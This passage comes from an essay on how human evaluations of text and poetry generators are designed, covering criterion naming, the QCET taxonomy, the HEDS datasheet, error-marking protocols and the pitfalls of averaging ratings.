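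If the team asks only about fluency, B scores half a point higher and the component that enforces form looks like a mistake. If it asks about metre or rhyme, A scores much higher. Both results are correct, but they measure different qualities, and only the problem definition determines which quality matters. A team that set out to write strict sonnets has succeeded with A, while a team that wanted readable verse for greeting cards might reasonably choose B.

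Combining the measures doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose the team rescales fluency to run from 0 to 1, which gives A 0.65 and B 0.775, and averages metre and rhyme into a single form score of 0.90 for A and 0.25 for B. If fluency has weight *w* and form has weight 1 − *w*, A wins whenever

0.65*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*) > 0.775*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*),

that is, whenever *w* is below about 0.84. The inherited questionnaire in effect sets the weight of form at zero, or close to it if typicality picks up a little. Few people who had set out to write sonnets would choose that weight deliberately.

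A system's score for metre also depends on whether evaluators count lines or whole poems. If a system gets the metre right in 90 percent of its lines and the errors fall independently, the chance that all fourteen lines of a sonnet are in metre is 0.9 to the fourteenth power, or about 23 percent.

*Chandomitra* (2025) turned ordinary sentences into Sanskrit verse in the Anushtubh metre, in one case by constraining the decoding of NLLB, a translation model. Three scholars with or working towards doctorates in Sanskrit judged a sample of 40 outputs from that model and another. The constrained model kept closely to the metre but scored slightly lower on syntactic coherence because its grammar was weaker. *Chandomitra* concludes that hard constraints often reduce fluency and naturalness.

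However, their question had its own flaw, because they defined syntactic coherence as both keeping to the metre and being grammatical. The constraint was meant to improve metre but was likely to damage grammar, so a model could change in both and still get the same score. Each scholar also rated a separate part of the sample, so the study couldn't measure whether they agreed.

### What readers respond to

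*Deep-speare* evaluated the same generator with two kinds of judge. In one test, which used 50 quatrains from each version of the system, crowdworkers guessed which of two quatrains was written by a human. They were right 74.2 percent of the time for a plain language model, 67.2 percent for a better one that also used spelling and the preceding lines, and 53.2 percent, close to chance, for the full system with its metre and rhyme components. Removing the metre component left accuracy at 53.2 percent.

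A professor of English literature also rated 120 quatrains from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each. The professor was a co-author and so knew the project's aims.

| Source of quatrain | Metre | Rhyme | Readability | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 4.00 | 1.57 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| Better language model | 4.07 | 1.53 | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Full system | 4.10 | 4.43 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
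| Human poets | 3.87 | 4.10 | 4.80 | 4.37 |

The crowdworkers could hardly tell the full system's poems from a human poet's, but the professor rated the system two points lower than the human on readability. The workers' accuracy fell most sharply where rhyme appeared, so they probably took rhyme as a sign that a human had written the poem.

*Deep-speare* goes further and concludes that lay readers largely ignore metre, but its own results give a reason to doubt this. The professor rated the plain model's metre 4.00 and the full system's 4.10, a small difference because a network trained on sonnets picks up the rhythm without a special component. If removing the component barely changed the metre, even workers who heard metre perfectly would have given the same answers. Testing whether lay readers notice metre would have required showing them verse in which it was broken.

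The table also shows why a team should ask about form and other qualities in the same study. Rhyme rose by almost three points with the full system, but readability fell from 3.10 to 2.70. With 30 quatrains from each source, that drop is a little under two standard errors, so it is weak evidence at best. If the study had asked only about readability, the full system would have looked worse, while ratings of rhyme alone would not have shown how far its output was from good poetry.

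In *Incorporating novelty, meaning, reaction and craft into computational poetry* (2017), Carolyn Lamb, Daniel Brown and Charles Clarke test TwitSonnet, a program that assembles sonnets from tweets. The program collects tweets on a topic, keeps those with about the right number of syllables and a rhyming partner, and ranks them by emotion, relevance and concrete imagery. It can also put the chosen lines in a meaningful order. The experiment compared poems made without ranking, with ranking, and with both ranking and reordering. Its questions matched the method well, but it found no difference between the three groups.

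The raters were 36 experts, who had published or performed their own poetry, and 35 people who had not, though most of the others read poetry or had written some. Each rater read eight poems and answered seven questions about liking, creativity, a named emotion, the topic, novelty, imagery and narrative cohesion. The largest difference was in the experts' cohesion scores, which averaged 2.84 without ranking, 3.13 with ranking, and 3.01 with both ranking and reordering. Individual scores varied far more, with standard deviations of almost 1.3, and no difference was statistically significant.

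In an earlier study by the same researchers, readers had preferred ranked poems, but crowdworkers had done the ranking. Because the new questions asked about the same qualities that the program ranked by, the null result pointed to specific possible causes, including the program's crude measures of emotion and imagery. A vague question about overall quality would have given the researchers less information about what went wrong.

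The researchers defined craft as skilful writing that makes good use of form, imagery and poetic devices, but their question about craft mentioned only imagery, and no other question asked about form. Such a question would have done little to separate the three groups, because all of them had passed the same filter for rhyme and syllables. But experts still complained in their comments that rhyme and metre came at the expense of content, and several would have preferred poems that didn't rhyme. Only these comments indicate that the form shared by every poem may have lowered all the scores.

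The choice of judges also matters. In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (2015), Lamb, Brown and Clarke asked non-experts to apply several leading sets of criteria for computer poetry to poems by human writers. With every set, the judges tended to prefer poems by novices to poems by professionals.

Large language models have made this problem more visible. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, ran two experiments in which non-experts read poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. The human poems were five from each of ten poets, as eWeek reported. In 16,340 judgements of authorship, participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, unless they were told that a poem came from an AI, which lowered their opinion of it.

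Porter and Machery think that the AI poems are simpler, so non-experts understand them more easily and mistake the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. If they are right, the scores partly measure how easy a poem is to read. A lower score for rhythm need not mean worse control, because a free-verse poem has no fixed metre to keep, and a poet who does use one may break it for effect. The human quatrains in the *Deep-speare* study also came last for metre, and the system's developers gave the same explanation. Davis (2024), replying to Porter and Machery in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, did not accept that the public's preference shows which poems are better.

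Studies with older systems had also found that readers identified authorship at close to chance. Hopkins and Kiela's readers in 2017 misattributed 48.6 percent of human poems and 53.8 percent of generated ones, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry. But they rated the human poems slightly higher for form, readability and emotion. So readers who can't tell whether a person wrote a poem can still rate human and generated poems differently on the qualities a team cares about.

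### Abstract and concrete questions in Finnish

In the same year as their genetic algorithm with the borrowed questions, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar evaluated a closely related one in *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing*, this time with questions generated by the program itself. For each poem, the program filled in thirteen templates from its own measurements. The resulting questions and statements covered whether italicised words rhymed or had assonance or consonance, whether two numbered lines had the same metre, whether a given line was positive, and whether certain words could be read as metaphors. Raters could agree, disagree or say that they didn't know. Five people judged each of 30 poems, and the researchers counted how often the majority agreed with the program.

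For the statements about metre and about positive and negative lines, the program picked lines at random, so the right answer was sometimes no. This was a sensible precaution, because raters who agreed with every statement would otherwise have made the program look perfect.

The answers were far more informative than a rating of 3.60 for mental images. Raters mostly confirmed the traditional kinds of rhyme, but often not the assonance and consonance. The program counted consonance whenever two words had the same consonants in the same positions, as in *jo* ("already") and *ja* ("and"). It applied this rule correctly, but people evidently didn't hear the consonance, even with the words in italics. The majority's answer matched the program's assessment 69 percent of the time when the statement said a line was positive, but only 28 percent when it said a line was negative. The researchers suspected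 that poetry expresses negativity differently from other kinds of text. On the statements about groups of related words, raters said they didn't know around 80 percent of the time.

The developers can tell from each of these results which component to look at. But the task took so long that five of the original fifteen raters gave up. The answers also don't show whether the poems are any good, which the researchers acknowledged was not the purpose. A program could identify its own rhymes perfectly and still write bad poems. To judge the poems' quality, a team would still need some broader questions.

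*Automatic Dialect Adaptation in Finnish and its Effect on Perceived Creativity* (2020) reused the six-question questionnaire from 2012. The study converted computer-generated poems from standard Finnish into regional dialects and tested the effect on readers in two ways. When raters answered the six questions, standard Finnish scored higher on all of them, and scores tended to be lower for dialects further from the standard. When raters instead saw two versions and chose which one a word suited better, they tended to associate "creative" and "original" with the dialect and "fluent" with standard Finnish.

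The two tests asked mostly about different qualities, and only being typical of a poem or "poem-like" appeared in both. Their results therefore need not conflict, although Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's survey treats them as opposites. A reader can, without contradiction, find a dialect poem harder to understand, less pleasant and more original. The format also changed, and seeing two versions side by side draws attention to the dialect in a way that rating one poem does not. We therefore can't tell from the study how much the questions and the format each contributed.

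It does show that the six questions, none of which mentions creativity or originality, are a poor substitute for asking about creativity. A team that studied perceived creativity using only the questionnaire would probably have reported that dialect makes poems seem less creative, but raters who heard the word "creative" said the reverse.

### Whether software can do the counting

An obvious objection to asking raters about metre and rhyme is that software can check both in every line a system produces, at almost no cost and without the effects of fatigue or an appealing subject. On this view, a team should use a program to assess form and save its raters for qualities that no program can measure.

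*Chandomitra* checked the metre of Sanskrit verse written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Of this verse, 31.2 percent was fully in metre, 21.6 percent had the right 32 syllables but broke the pattern, and 27.5 percent was one or two syllables too long or too short. The rest was further off. A rater's score of 3 for metre would not have distinguished a verse that was one syllable short from one with the wrong pattern throughout, though the two faults need different fixes.

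*Shaer* (2026), on Arabic poetry, used a neural classifier that estimates how likely each verse is to be in each metre. One of its measures takes the classifier's best guess for every verse, lets the majority decide for the poem, and reports how many poems match the requested metre. This is forgiving, because a poem can pass with several faulty verses. A second measure, called metre conformity, is stricter. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the classifier gives the requested metre in a poem's *n* verses, the poem's score is their geometric mean:

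(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A poem whose four verses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 passes the majority vote, but its conformity is only about 0.52, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. One bad verse lowers the score sharply, perhaps much as it would spoil the poem for a listener. *Shaer* also used human evaluation.

However, the form a program counts can differ from the form readers hear. The Finnish consonance is the clearest case, since the program counted it correctly and readers still didn't notice it. The count itself can also be disputed. *Deep-speare* tests its rhyme component against a standard American pronouncing dictionary, and reports as an error that the dictionary does not treat "queen" and "been" as rhyming. But many Americans pronounce "been" like "bin", and for them the dictionary is right. The paper also notes that a modern dictionary may misjudge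 the rhymes of old sonnets. And a count treats every departure from the metre as a fault, including those a good poet makes on purpose.

It also matters which poems the software checks. *Deep-speare* tested its rhyme and metre components on sonnets by human poets. The rhyme component scored 0.91 out of 1 on a combined measure of how many rhymes it found and how many of its finds were right, against 0.74 for a simple spelling rule. The metre component agreed with the dictionary on stress for 74 percent of words, below the 80 percent of an older method. These results show what the components had learned about rhyme and stress, but not how well the generated poems rhymed or scanned.

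Using an LLM judge does not replace measuring metre and rhyme directly, either. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared human experts with language models as judges of 150 generated poems in the Tang style, which has strict rules of sound. The experts found serious faults of prosody, but the models failed to mark the poems down for them. The experts and models agreed somewhat on theme and authenticity of language, but even there the correlations were only about 0.3. For poems by Qwen, the generator the experts liked best, human and machine scores had no significant correlation on any quality.

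*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) gives a possible reason. On a test set of 40 modern Greek poems, Claude 4.5 identified between 26.9 and 53.8 percent of rhymes correctly, depending on whether it reasoned step by step. The best open model reached 26.9 percent. To improve on this, the study added a filter with explicit rules of sound. Models have advanced quickly since these tests, so newer ones may identify rhyme better, but a team would need to check this in its own language before relying on one.

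Human ratings can also fail as a check on form because they cover too few poems. *Pashto poetry generation* asked the right questions, covering rhyme and rhythm as well as meaning and coherence, but its two experts rated only two poems from each of two models. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model scored 0.60 for rhyme and the other 0.57, and four poems are too few for that gap to show which model rhymes better.

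I would still give the objection a good deal of weight when the claim is only that a system keeps to a stated rule.

For a claim that a model writes regular verse, a careful count of the lines that follow the metre and rhyme scheme, checked by a specialist on a sample, is better evidence than the impressions of three crowdworkers. A claim that readers will hear the verse as regular, or enjoy it more, requires asking readers.

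Hämäläinen and Leiviskä restate the demand that questions match the method as a check on the human evaluation alone. A team that counts metre and rhyme with reliable software, and asks people only about emotion and readability, would fail that check even though it had measured everything it modelled. It seems fairer to judge the counts and the ratings together. The 2019 genetic algorithm would still fall short, because its paper reported neither a count nor a rating of the rhymes in the finished poems.

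## The case for a shared set of quality criteria

If every team derives its evaluation questions from its own task and model, each evaluation may suit its own system, but results become hard to compare across teams. Teams already use the same name, such as "fluency", for different qualities. Anya Belz, David Howcroft, Simon Mille, Craig Thomson and several colleagues argue that this confusion holds back the whole field. They say nobody can safely draw a conclusion from several independent evaluations until the same name means the same quality. They propose a standard list of criteria, each with one name and one definition.

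### The survey of 165 papers

The main evidence that criterion names are unreliable comes from a survey by Howcroft and colleagues. They collected all 578 papers from the main specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019, and kept the 165 that reported a human evaluation. Papers often assess several criteria, so these 165 contained 478 evaluations of a single criterion.

The papers used 204 different names for their criteria. To find out how many different qualities these names referred to, nine of the survey's authors read whatever definition and question each paper gave, judged what it had actually assessed, and grouped similar cases. They gave each of the 71 resulting groups a standard name. By this count, about two-thirds of the original names were redundant.

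These annotators often had little information to work from. Papers omitted the question put to raters in 311 cases, the definition of the criterion in 279, and its name in 98.

"Fluency" was one of the most common names in the papers, but the annotators judged that only 17 evaluations had assessed fluency in their sense of the word, which put it joint seventh. Grammaticality and usefulness for a task tied for first, with 39 each. Papers used "fluency" for 15 different things, "readability" for 10 and "clarity" for 4.

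Another 50 questions mentioned two or more criteria at once, as in "how grammatical and readable is this text?" If one system is more grammatical and the other more readable, each rater has to decide privately which matters more. The question about Sanskrit verse that combined metre with grammar had the same fault.

### Disagreement among the annotators

The annotators also had trouble agreeing on what a paper had measured. Howcroft and colleagues measured their agreement twice, each time on ten papers from outside the survey, using Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). They gave partial credit for overlapping answers. For example, if one annotator chose grammaticality and fluency and another chose only grammaticality, they shared one of two criteria, which counted as half agreement.

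In the first test, five annotators reached an alpha of 0.20 on the choice of criterion. After the team revised its instructions, all nine annotators reached 0.12. Pairs who first settled on a joint answer reached 0.19, and the five annotators who agreed best with everyone else reached 0.25. Those five agreed much more on two more concrete questions, reaching 0.73 on the type of data that raters produced and 0.64 on the type of rating scale. All these scores come from earlier versions of the instructions, which the team improved once more before annotating all 165 papers.

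Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to a lack of detail in the papers about what was assessed. If they are right, this supports their argument, because if nine specialists with written guidelines can't agree on what a fluency score measured, ordinary readers are unlikely to work it out. But the categories may also contribute to the disagreement. The 71 include separate entries for "quality of outputs" and "goodness of outputs in their own right", and people could easily disagree about which one fits even if a paper printed its question in full.

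Better reporting would solve the first of these two problems, but the second would carry over into any standard list built from the same categories. Researchers could find out which matters more by repeating the test on papers that report both the definition and the question. If agreement stayed low, the categories would need revising.

The disagreement also makes the survey's counts less certain. If annotators sometimes gave different labels to the same quality, they would have counted more meanings of "fluency" than exist. Eight of the 15 meanings are combinations, such as grammaticality with readability, and the printed list contains one combination twice. So 15 is best read as a sign that usage varies a lot, rather than as an exact count.

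A separate survey of 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 supports that weaker conclusion. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) found more than 27 criteria across these papers. Nearly half of the papers that reported fluency had assessed grammaticality or naturalness instead. About half of those that reported coherence had assessed something else, such as whether the reply was relevant.

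### How QCET defines a criterion

Howcroft and colleagues warned that their 71 criteria were not ready for other researchers to use as a standard. In 2025, Belz and colleagues published a successor, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET), which covers both human evaluation and automatic metrics for all kinds of language systems.

To identify the criterion in an existing experiment, a researcher asks, "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" Belz and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that look very different. In one, eight people booked flights by talking to a dialogue system. In the other, 200 people used two search algorithms to look for information. Both experiments measured how long people took, so in both, a better system is one that lets people finish their task faster. The number of people and the kind of task are part of the set-up and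 don't change the criterion, which is called Task Completion Speed in QCET.

The idea of separating a criterion from the way researchers assess it comes from Belz, Mille and Howcroft's 2020 classification, *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*. They describe the mode of an evaluation by three choices. It can be subjective or objective, it can show raters one system at a time or several together, and it can judge the text itself or its effect on something else, such as a reader's performance at a task. QCET then builds up an evaluation in two stages:

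quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure

evaluation measure + experiment design = evaluation method

For the sonnet generator, the criterion might be how well a poem keeps to its metre. Rating poems subjectively, one at a time, would turn this criterion into a measure. Specifying three raters, 50 subjects and a scale from 1 to 5 would turn the measure into a method another laboratory could carry out.

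Belz and colleagues expect that two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion, on the same systems, task and data, will usually agree about which system is better, even if their modes and designs differ. This expectation is the main reason for wanting shared criteria, but it may not always hold. Because the choice of raters is part of the design, a poet and a crowdworker who answer the same question about metre count as assessing the same criterion, even if they hear the metre differently.

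To find the standard name for a criterion, a researcher works down the taxonomy in three steps:

1. Decide what the evaluator must compare the output with. It may be nothing, the system's input, a set of target outputs such as human translations, or something outside the system, such as a style guide or the facts about a football match.
2. Decide what type of quality is at stake. Correctness means that there are errors to count, so a perfect output is one with no errors. Goodness, as with fluency, has a better and a worse end but no clear point of perfection. A feature, such as complexity, may be desirable in one system and undesirable in another.
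3. Decide whether the criterion concerns the form of the output, its content, or both together.

Grammaticality, for example, needs no comparison, is a type of correctness and concerns form. The 111 end nodes below these three levels each have a definition that begins "A better system", an example from the literature and sample questions for raters. The shorter conference version, *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), gives the total as 114.

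Belz and colleagues expanded the 71 criteria to 92, then checked them against 120 more papers from 2022 to 2024. Those papers contained 455 uses of a criterion but added only 19 new criteria, nearly all from automatic metrics. They call this strong validation. It is good evidence that the list covers what researchers assess, but not that two researchers would put the same evaluation under the same node, which the 2020 annotators struggled to do.

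The three fluency papers from 2020 show how useful and how hard the sorting can be. Belz and colleagues put the first, which gave little explanation beyond the word itself, under Fluency, though they note that seeing the actual question might change their minds. They put Van de Cruys's poetry paper under Grammaticality, and the third, which required correct grammar and correct logic, under both Grammaticality and Coherence. The sorting makes it clear that a poem generator that beats a rival on the second paper's "fluency" might lose on the third's without contradiction.

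The third paper is harder to place than this suggests. Later in the same work, Belz and colleagues call its second quality "logicality" instead of coherence. The taxonomy also has a node called Semantic Correctness, which a note describes as being about logically sound output, and it seems to fit at least as well. Belz and colleagues built the taxonomy and still gave one short definition two labels, so other users will probably disagree about labels too.

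QCET does have a sensible rule to go by the question when a criterion's name, definition and question conflict. Novikova and colleagues reported a score for "naturalness" in 2018, but had asked raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, so Belz and colleagues file that score under Native Speaker Likeness. The two criteria differ, since a native speaker could well say "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but it would not be natural in the middle of a recipe.

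### Where iambic pentameter belongs

It is less obvious where to put the criterion "keeps iambic pentameter". The closest match by description is Poeticness (form), which covers the formal characteristics of a poem, including alliteration, rhythm, rhyme and metre. Raters judge it from the poem alone. But other nodes fit better if the team sets up its evaluation differently:

| How the team assesses metre | What it compares the poem with | QCET end node |
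|---|---|---|
| Raters judge how well the poem keeps a metre | Nothing else | Poeticness (form) |
| The user chooses one of several metres, and raters identify the one they hear | The user's request | Control over Style |
| A specialist counts departures from written rules of metre | The rules | Adherence to Style Guide |

Belz and colleagues would probably defend this result, because "better" means something different in each of the three evaluations. In the second, a poem in perfect iambic pentameter fails if the user asked for another metre.

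The first row is more of a problem. QCET classes Poeticness as a feature, which a team may want more or less of, but a misplaced stress in a strict sonnet is a countable error. The branch for errors of form that are visible in the text alone has nodes only for grammar, spelling and pronunciation.

Poeticness (form) also combines qualities that can vary separately. In the *Deep-speare* ratings, the full system scored far higher than the plain language model on rhyme but barely higher on metre. If one laboratory asks about rhyme and another about metre, and both report a score for Poeticness (form), they are using the same standard name for different qualities, which QCET is supposed to prevent.

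This is fairly easy to fix, because Belz and colleagues designed the taxonomy so that others can add to it. Some nodes already have narrower ones beneath them, such as Native Speaker Likeness under Humanlikeness. Metre and rhyme could become separate nodes under Poeticness (form). Until then, a poetry team should report both the standard name and the exact question it asked.

### What the HEDS datasheet records

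A standard list of criteria is of little use if researchers still leave out the questions they asked evaluators. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form for reporting an evaluation in full. Anastasia Shimorina and Belz introduced it in 2021, and *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the current version. Belz and Thomson would like researchers to complete it before the experiment, as part of publicly registering the design. The form has also helped researchers match the original conditions when reproducing earlier evaluations.

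The form has five sections, on the paper and its resources, the systems, the experiment, the quality criteria and ethics. In the experiment section, researchers report how many outputs the raters judged and how they selected those outputs. They also report who the raters were, how they recruited, trained and paid them, and what the raters saw on the screen. Researchers complete the criteria section once for each quality they assess, giving the name and definition that raters saw, the exact question, the rating scale, how they combined the answers and the level of agreement. They also match their own name for the criterion to a standard one, such as a QCET node, again giving most weight to the question.

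If each of the 478 evaluations had come with such a form, the survey's annotators would have had to guess far less. Similar forms would have helped Hämäläinen and Alnajjar look for mismatches.

But researchers don't have to explain on the form why a criterion suits the task. They choose the task from a list that includes summarisation, translation and question answering, and the instructions tell them to treat it as independent of the method. They also don't have to state what would count as success, or what they built or changed. The team with the metre filter could therefore complete the form correctly, recording that it had asked "How fluent is this poem?", without explaining why it chose that question.

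A careful reader with both the paper and the datasheet could still notice the mismatch, but two more questions on the form would make it easier to spot. The first would be about what the team wanted the system to do, and the second about how each criterion relates to that aim. The answers would be harder to standardise than a count of raters, but the form already has plenty of free-text boxes.

### What a descriptive taxonomy can settle

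QCET has the same gap, which Belz and colleagues left on purpose. They call their approach descriptive, like that of a modern dictionary, which records how people use words. They collected the criteria researchers already use and, where possible, chose the most common name for each. In their view, telling researchers what they ought to assess would be very hard to justify objectively.

This makes QCET well suited to showing what an evaluation measured, but it can't show whether that was the right thing to measure. Fluency has its own node in the taxonomy, so a team that asks about it in clear terms has made no mistake by QCET's standards. Whether fluency is relevant to a metre filter depends on the team's aims, which QCET doesn't cover. QCET alone therefore doesn't solve the Great Misalignment Problem, because a field could standardise the names of all its criteria and still ask questions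 that don't fit its aims.

A descriptive list also leaves out any quality that nobody has assessed, however important it may be. While expanding the taxonomy, Belz and colleagues added nodes that seemed logically necessary, but removed any for which they could find no example in the literature. This keeps the list grounded in practice. They acknowledge that criteria from outside their sample of papers may be missing, and rely on later additions to fill the gaps.

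Belz and colleagues offer QCET as a guide for designing new evaluations, but their worked example shows how much developers must decide for themselves. A company wants to summarise the selling points of holiday accommodation. Before consulting the taxonomy, it decides that better summaries would have better language, cover the main selling points, contain fewer mistakes and come close to a target length. For better language, it could then choose Grammaticality, as Kamath and colleagues did when they built such a system in 2024, or the broader Humanlikeness, depending on the developers' own view of quality.

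A team can use the standard list and still derive its questions from the task. It first defines what it wants and then looks for the matching node, which forces it to be precise about what it means by "better language". It can also ask itself the taxonomy's central question, which is what makes one system better than another. If the team thinks a better system is one that keeps the metre, but its evaluation measures fluency, the mismatch is obvious.

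### General criteria and a specialised protocol

The alternative to general questions is a procedure built for one kind of text. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents one for computer-written reports of basketball games. Three people each mark every mistake they can find in a report, looking up the facts as they go, rather than rating its accuracy on a scale. They correct each mistake and label it as one of six types, such as a wrong number or a wrong name. The researchers then combine the three sets of marks by majority vote.

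The work requires care and some knowledge of basketball. To qualify, crowdworkers had to find at least 70 percent of the known errors in a sample text. Eighteen people took the test. Ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and one passed but took no further part, which left three to do the job. They checked 21 reports of about 290 words each and found 418 errors, roughly 20 per report.

Agreement on the type of error was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. Thomson and Reiter calculated this after correcting marks that broke their guidelines, so the raw agreement was presumably lower. It also varied a good deal between types:

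| Type of error | Errors found | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 124 (67%) |
| Wrong name | 105 | 75 (71%) |
| Wrong word | 80 | 29 (36%) |
| Misleading context | 19 | 7 (37%) |

Some wrong words are clear mistakes, such as saying a team outscored its opponents when it scored fewer points. Others depend on judgement, such as calling a team's first half "strong". When the annotators disagreed, it was most often because one had missed an error that the other two caught.

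Each report cost about 30 US dollars to evaluate, with 8 dollars going to each of the three workers and a 20 percent fee to Amazon. The researchers also spent about half an hour on each report. At that rate, evaluating 170 texts, the median number that Mei and colleagues found in recent papers, would cost about 5,100 dollars and take 85 hours of a researcher's time. Few teams will do this for one quality among several, and Thomson and Reiter did not expect them to. They intended the protocol mainly as a standard for testing cheaper methods.

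In 2017, Wiseman and colleagues proposed an automatic measure of accuracy for these reports, and later systems scored above 90 percent on it. Thomson and Reiter compared an extended version of the measure with their annotators' marks. It found only 34 percent of the wrong numbers and 39 percent of the wrong names, and it could not detect the other types of error.

The following year, in *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) had the same three people mark the errors in 90 reports and invited other teams to find them more cheaply. The best entries' results were encouraging, but every automatic entry struggled with errors involving calculation or inference.

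The marks also gave developers more information than a single accuracy score. In 60 of the reports, the newest of three systems averaged 5.5 wrong numbers per text, against 7.9 and 10.4 for the others. But it made more errors of context, 1.7 per text against 0.6 and 0.3. A typical one implied that a player was on the other team. Its developers could see that their design handled numbers better but still had trouble matching players to their teams.

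The protocol's focus on basketball explains at most part of this agreement. Accuracy is easier to agree on than most qualities because people can check a score against the record of the game. The workers were also carefully selected and earned about 20 dollars an hour. A protocol designed for humour in headlines could be just as specialised and produce much less agreement.

A specialised procedure does not require a specialised criterion. QCET lists this protocol under Factual Truth, where a better system produces fewer untruths about the real world. The basketball subject matter, the six types of error and the qualifying test all belong to the mode and design. A team that checks medical reports could use different annotators and sources and still assess the same quality.

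QCET can also clear up an ambiguity in the word "accuracy". The basketball systems had no data about upcoming games but often named a team's next opponent. If the guess was right, Thomson and Reiter did not count it as an error, because they thought readers cared about what was true. A researcher who wanted to know whether the system kept to its data would count it as an error. In QCET, keeping to the data is a separate criterion called Absence of Additions. Two papers that used "accuracy" for both criteria could rank the same systems differently without either being wrong.

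Liang and Li propose five standard criteria for chatbots alone, a position between one list for the whole field and a procedure for each task. They defined the criteria using dictionaries and research on language and education, so they are more willing than Belz and colleagues to say that a paper has misused a word. A short list for one task is easier to learn than 111 nodes, and it could include qualities that the general list handles badly, such as metre and rhyme for poetry. But even within one task, the right questions depend on a team's aims. The chatbot developers who added a memory to prevent contradictions would need to ask about contradictions, whether or not the five criteria covered them.

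The error-marking approach suits strict metre well. Verse specialists could mark each misplaced stress, say what kind of fault it was, and settle differences by majority vote. They would sometimes disagree about a line with more than one plausible reading, as the basketball annotators did. One sentence in the 2021 reports contained seven or nine errors, depending on which player the annotator thought it was meant to describe.

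Marking errors works less well for qualities that depend more on interpretation. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) had three annotators mark errors in texts generated from data. Their agreement (alpha) on whole systems was 0.81 for incorrect facts but close to zero for misleading statements. Agreement on individual words was only 0.37, so annotators can reach similar verdicts on a system without marking the same words. A poem's emotional effect has no errors to mark, so a team would have to ask readers how the poem affected them.

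## The case for judging the text regardless of how it was made

Ritchie's argument for judging creative programs by their results applies to any text generator. For example, a greeting-card publisher choosing between two verse generators wants to know which one writes verses that customers will like. The customers never see the program, so a question about a component that only one generator has doesn't help the publisher choose.

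There are also practical reasons to ignore the method. Comparing systems with different designs requires a common measure, and companies often keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't derive questions from them. A general-purpose language model also has no separate component for rhyme or humour. Someone who prompts it for a funny headline hasn't modelled humour in Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's sense, but it is still reasonable to ask readers whether the headline is funny.

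These arguments count against matching the questions to the method, but not against matching them to the problem definition. A team needs to define the problem even if it only prompts a language model. People who would ignore the method also disagree about what to evaluate. Some ask whether the text passes as human, some ask which of two texts readers prefer, and others measure whether the text helps someone do a task.

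### Passing as human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. Researchers who use such a test on generated text don't have to define quality, because human writing is the standard. *Deep-speare* used a version of it, asking crowdworkers to pick out the human-written quatrain.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tried the test on GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. They asked 780 crowdworkers to read five short passages each (stories, local news articles or recipes) and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. The workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9 percent, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3.

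The workers' explanations cast doubt on the conclusion that GPT-3 wrote as well as people did. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of them and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Workers cited spelling mistakes as evidence both of a human author and of a machine. One worker thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story. Agreement between workers was close to zero.

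Training helped a little. Workers who first practised on three examples, with the answers explained, reached 55 percent accuracy and commented on content about twice as often. But the improvement wasn't statistically significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved much since GPT-3. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, points out that generated text can now be better than human text, and that comparing it with a human reference makes no sense when it is. A human-or-machine test has the same problem, since a system could fail it by writing too well. The result also depends on which human texts the researchers choose. Clark and colleagues took their human stories from Reddit without selecting for quality, so matching them was a modest achievement.

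For most tasks, the goal isn't to pass as human. A recipe should produce the dish, whoever wrote it. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) consider the human-or-machine test acceptable because it measures whether people can tell the texts apart, not which ones they prefer. Someone who studies fake product reviews needs to know this, but a team working on poetry usually doesn't.

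### What an average rating assumes

Most researchers in 2022 collected ratings and averaged them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used the economic theory of choice to work out when such averages show which system people prefer.

One assumption is that a system is as good as its average text, but people may disagree. If a chatbot for children occasionally swears, its owner may consider it unusable, however good its other answers are.

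Rounding can also rank the worse system higher. Suppose a rater values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but rounds up to give a whole-number mark from 1 to 5. Every poem by system X is worth 2.9 to this rater, so X averages 3. Half of system Y's poems are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s, and Y averages 3.5. Y scores higher, although its poems are worth only 2.6 on average. This can happen only when the systems are fairly close, but in research they often are.

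When we average scores, we also assume that a point means the same to every rater. If three raters give X a 4 and Y a 3, while a fourth gives X a 1 and Y a 5, Y has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.25. The fourth rater may care that much more, or may just use the whole scale, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

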